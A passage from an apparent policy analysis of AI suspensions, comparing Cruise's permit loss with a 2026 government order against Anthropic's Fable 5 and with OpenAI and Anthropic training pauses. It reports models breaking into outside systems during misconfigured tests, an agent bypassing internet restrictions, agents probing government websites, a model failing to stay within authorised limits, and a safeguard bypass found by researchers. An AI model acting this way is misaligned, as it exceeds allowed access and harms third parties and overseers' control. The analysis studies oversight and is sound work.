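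As its second reason, the department said Cruise had not shown it the part of a video that recorded what the car did after the first impact. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video at meetings with officials, and that employees who knew what was missing had not pointed it out. The firm blamed bad judgement and did not find a deliberate plan to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

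The suspension was partial, because Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board. The department set no end date and said it would restore the permits once Cruise met its requirements. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

Cruise's misleading account was itself a breach, and the department treated it as a separate ground for suspension, much as aviation and nuclear regulators treat dishonesty. But the case does not show that the department would have acted on that ground alone, because without the injury there would have been no video to withhold.

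A permit also makes a suspension easier. Cruise needed the department's permission to put driverless cars on the road, so officials could withdraw that permission. No American agency issues a comparable permit for releasing a general-purpose AI model, so the government had to use a different power against Anthropic.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone.

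Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives about three weeks, and McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives 19 days. Anthropic's dates match McCann's count. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, the government lifted it on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Two weeks fits only the first partial return, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter allowing this did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

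The government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about what happened next. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or remove the model. It also cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Bove, relaying a Politico report, also writes that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The two accounts are partly compatible if officials asked for a withdrawal without explaining the threat.

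Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. It also complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail. Anthropic nevertheless accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

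Anthropic made a stronger argument after later tests, reporting that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If so, switching off Fable 5 removed little of the danger, because anybody who wanted this help could get it elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials who had just received the report could not have known the results.

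The government did not publish conditions for lifting the order. Government researchers tested the model's safeguards with and without Anthropic's new filter. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious weaknesses quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises go far beyond the fault that led to the suspension. A company with its main product offline has little bargaining power, which is a good reason for the law to limit what an official may demand in return for a restart.

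Homewood and colleagues' warning about hasty fixes also applies here. Anthropic built the filter in less than three weeks, and the pressure to restore the service left the company less time to reduce how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. Under the proposal, a technique's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic wants to base its response on the score. A scale agreed in advance could have narrowed the argument in June, since both sides would at least have been discussing the same four questions. Anyone applying a similar scale to skipped tests would not know whether there was a hidden weakness or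 how severe it was.

Fable 5's suspension turned on whether its safeguards were good enough, which is a question for an adequacy review, and did not follow from a procedural breach. Neither the government nor Anthropic described a required test that the company had skipped. Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from any reported technique. The case therefore shows that officials will stop a model without proof of harm, but it doesn't show that they will stop one because a required step was missed.

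### The pauses of August and September

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, critics accused OpenAI of another breach. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. On Calvin's reading, OpenAI could not continue development at that level until it had put the prescribed safeguards in place.

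Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later in the month it announced the two-week pause in training shown in the table. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date its largest planned training run could go ahead.

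These measures came close to the halting conditions in OpenAI's framework, because they followed from a possible dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Outside investigators did not prompt them. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the break-in on 26 August, after the pause had begun and two days before the large training run resumed. OpenAI may have waited for their conclusions before resuming, but the timing does not prove it.

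Anthropic's pause was more directly connected to procedure. At the end of July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Misconfiguring a test is a procedural failure, but this one had already affected other people, so even a rule that considered only outcomes would have justified a response.

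Press reports gave different causes for OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it, because OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough. Resuming without internet access was at least a verifiable change.

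OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The required step worked as intended because staff ran the tests and the company acted on a bad result. If staff had skipped the tests, as in Breach B, OpenAI might have released the model on schedule and an auditor might have found the omission months later, when customers would have had something to lose from a suspension.

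### What so few cases can show

None of the six stops happened solely because an audit had found a breach. Cruise's came after an injury, Fable 5's after a report of a weakness, and the others after incidents or bad test results. In the closest case, Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 in 2024 because it had missed a test, though it knew of no harm. But Microsoft noticed the omission itself within hours, when few people relied on the model.

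Compliance audits of AI developers are so new that they have had little opportunity to cause a suspension, so the record so far does not show that companies and governments have considered such breaches and decided they do not deserve one. Even if auditors had reported serious breaches at three companies and none had suspended its model, the true share of such findings that lead to a suspension could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

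The sample is also skewed towards dramatic events. Journalists hear about a break-in or a model that disappears overnight, but seldom about a company that finds a missing test, switches off one function for two days and runs the test. Companies may have handled many breaches this way, or ignored them. Five of the six stops involve the same two developers during one unusually tense summer, so they are not independent evidence of how the industry behaves.

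In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose to pause training, testing and unreleased models, while the government forced the withdrawal of a model in public use. Companies may stop more readily when customers lose nothing, or they may have paused training and testing because most of the incidents happened there.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived and restored it in under three weeks, so a developer cannot claim that a leading model is too widely used to switch off. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could use those instead. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, though, so the case provides little evidence of how a shutdown would affect a hospital that has relied on a model for six months.

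Anthropic's annual procedural reviews could provide more direct evidence, because they will check for this kind of breach. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the results. If it published each finding and how it responded, including cases where it left a model running, outsiders could begin to compare how it handles different breaches.
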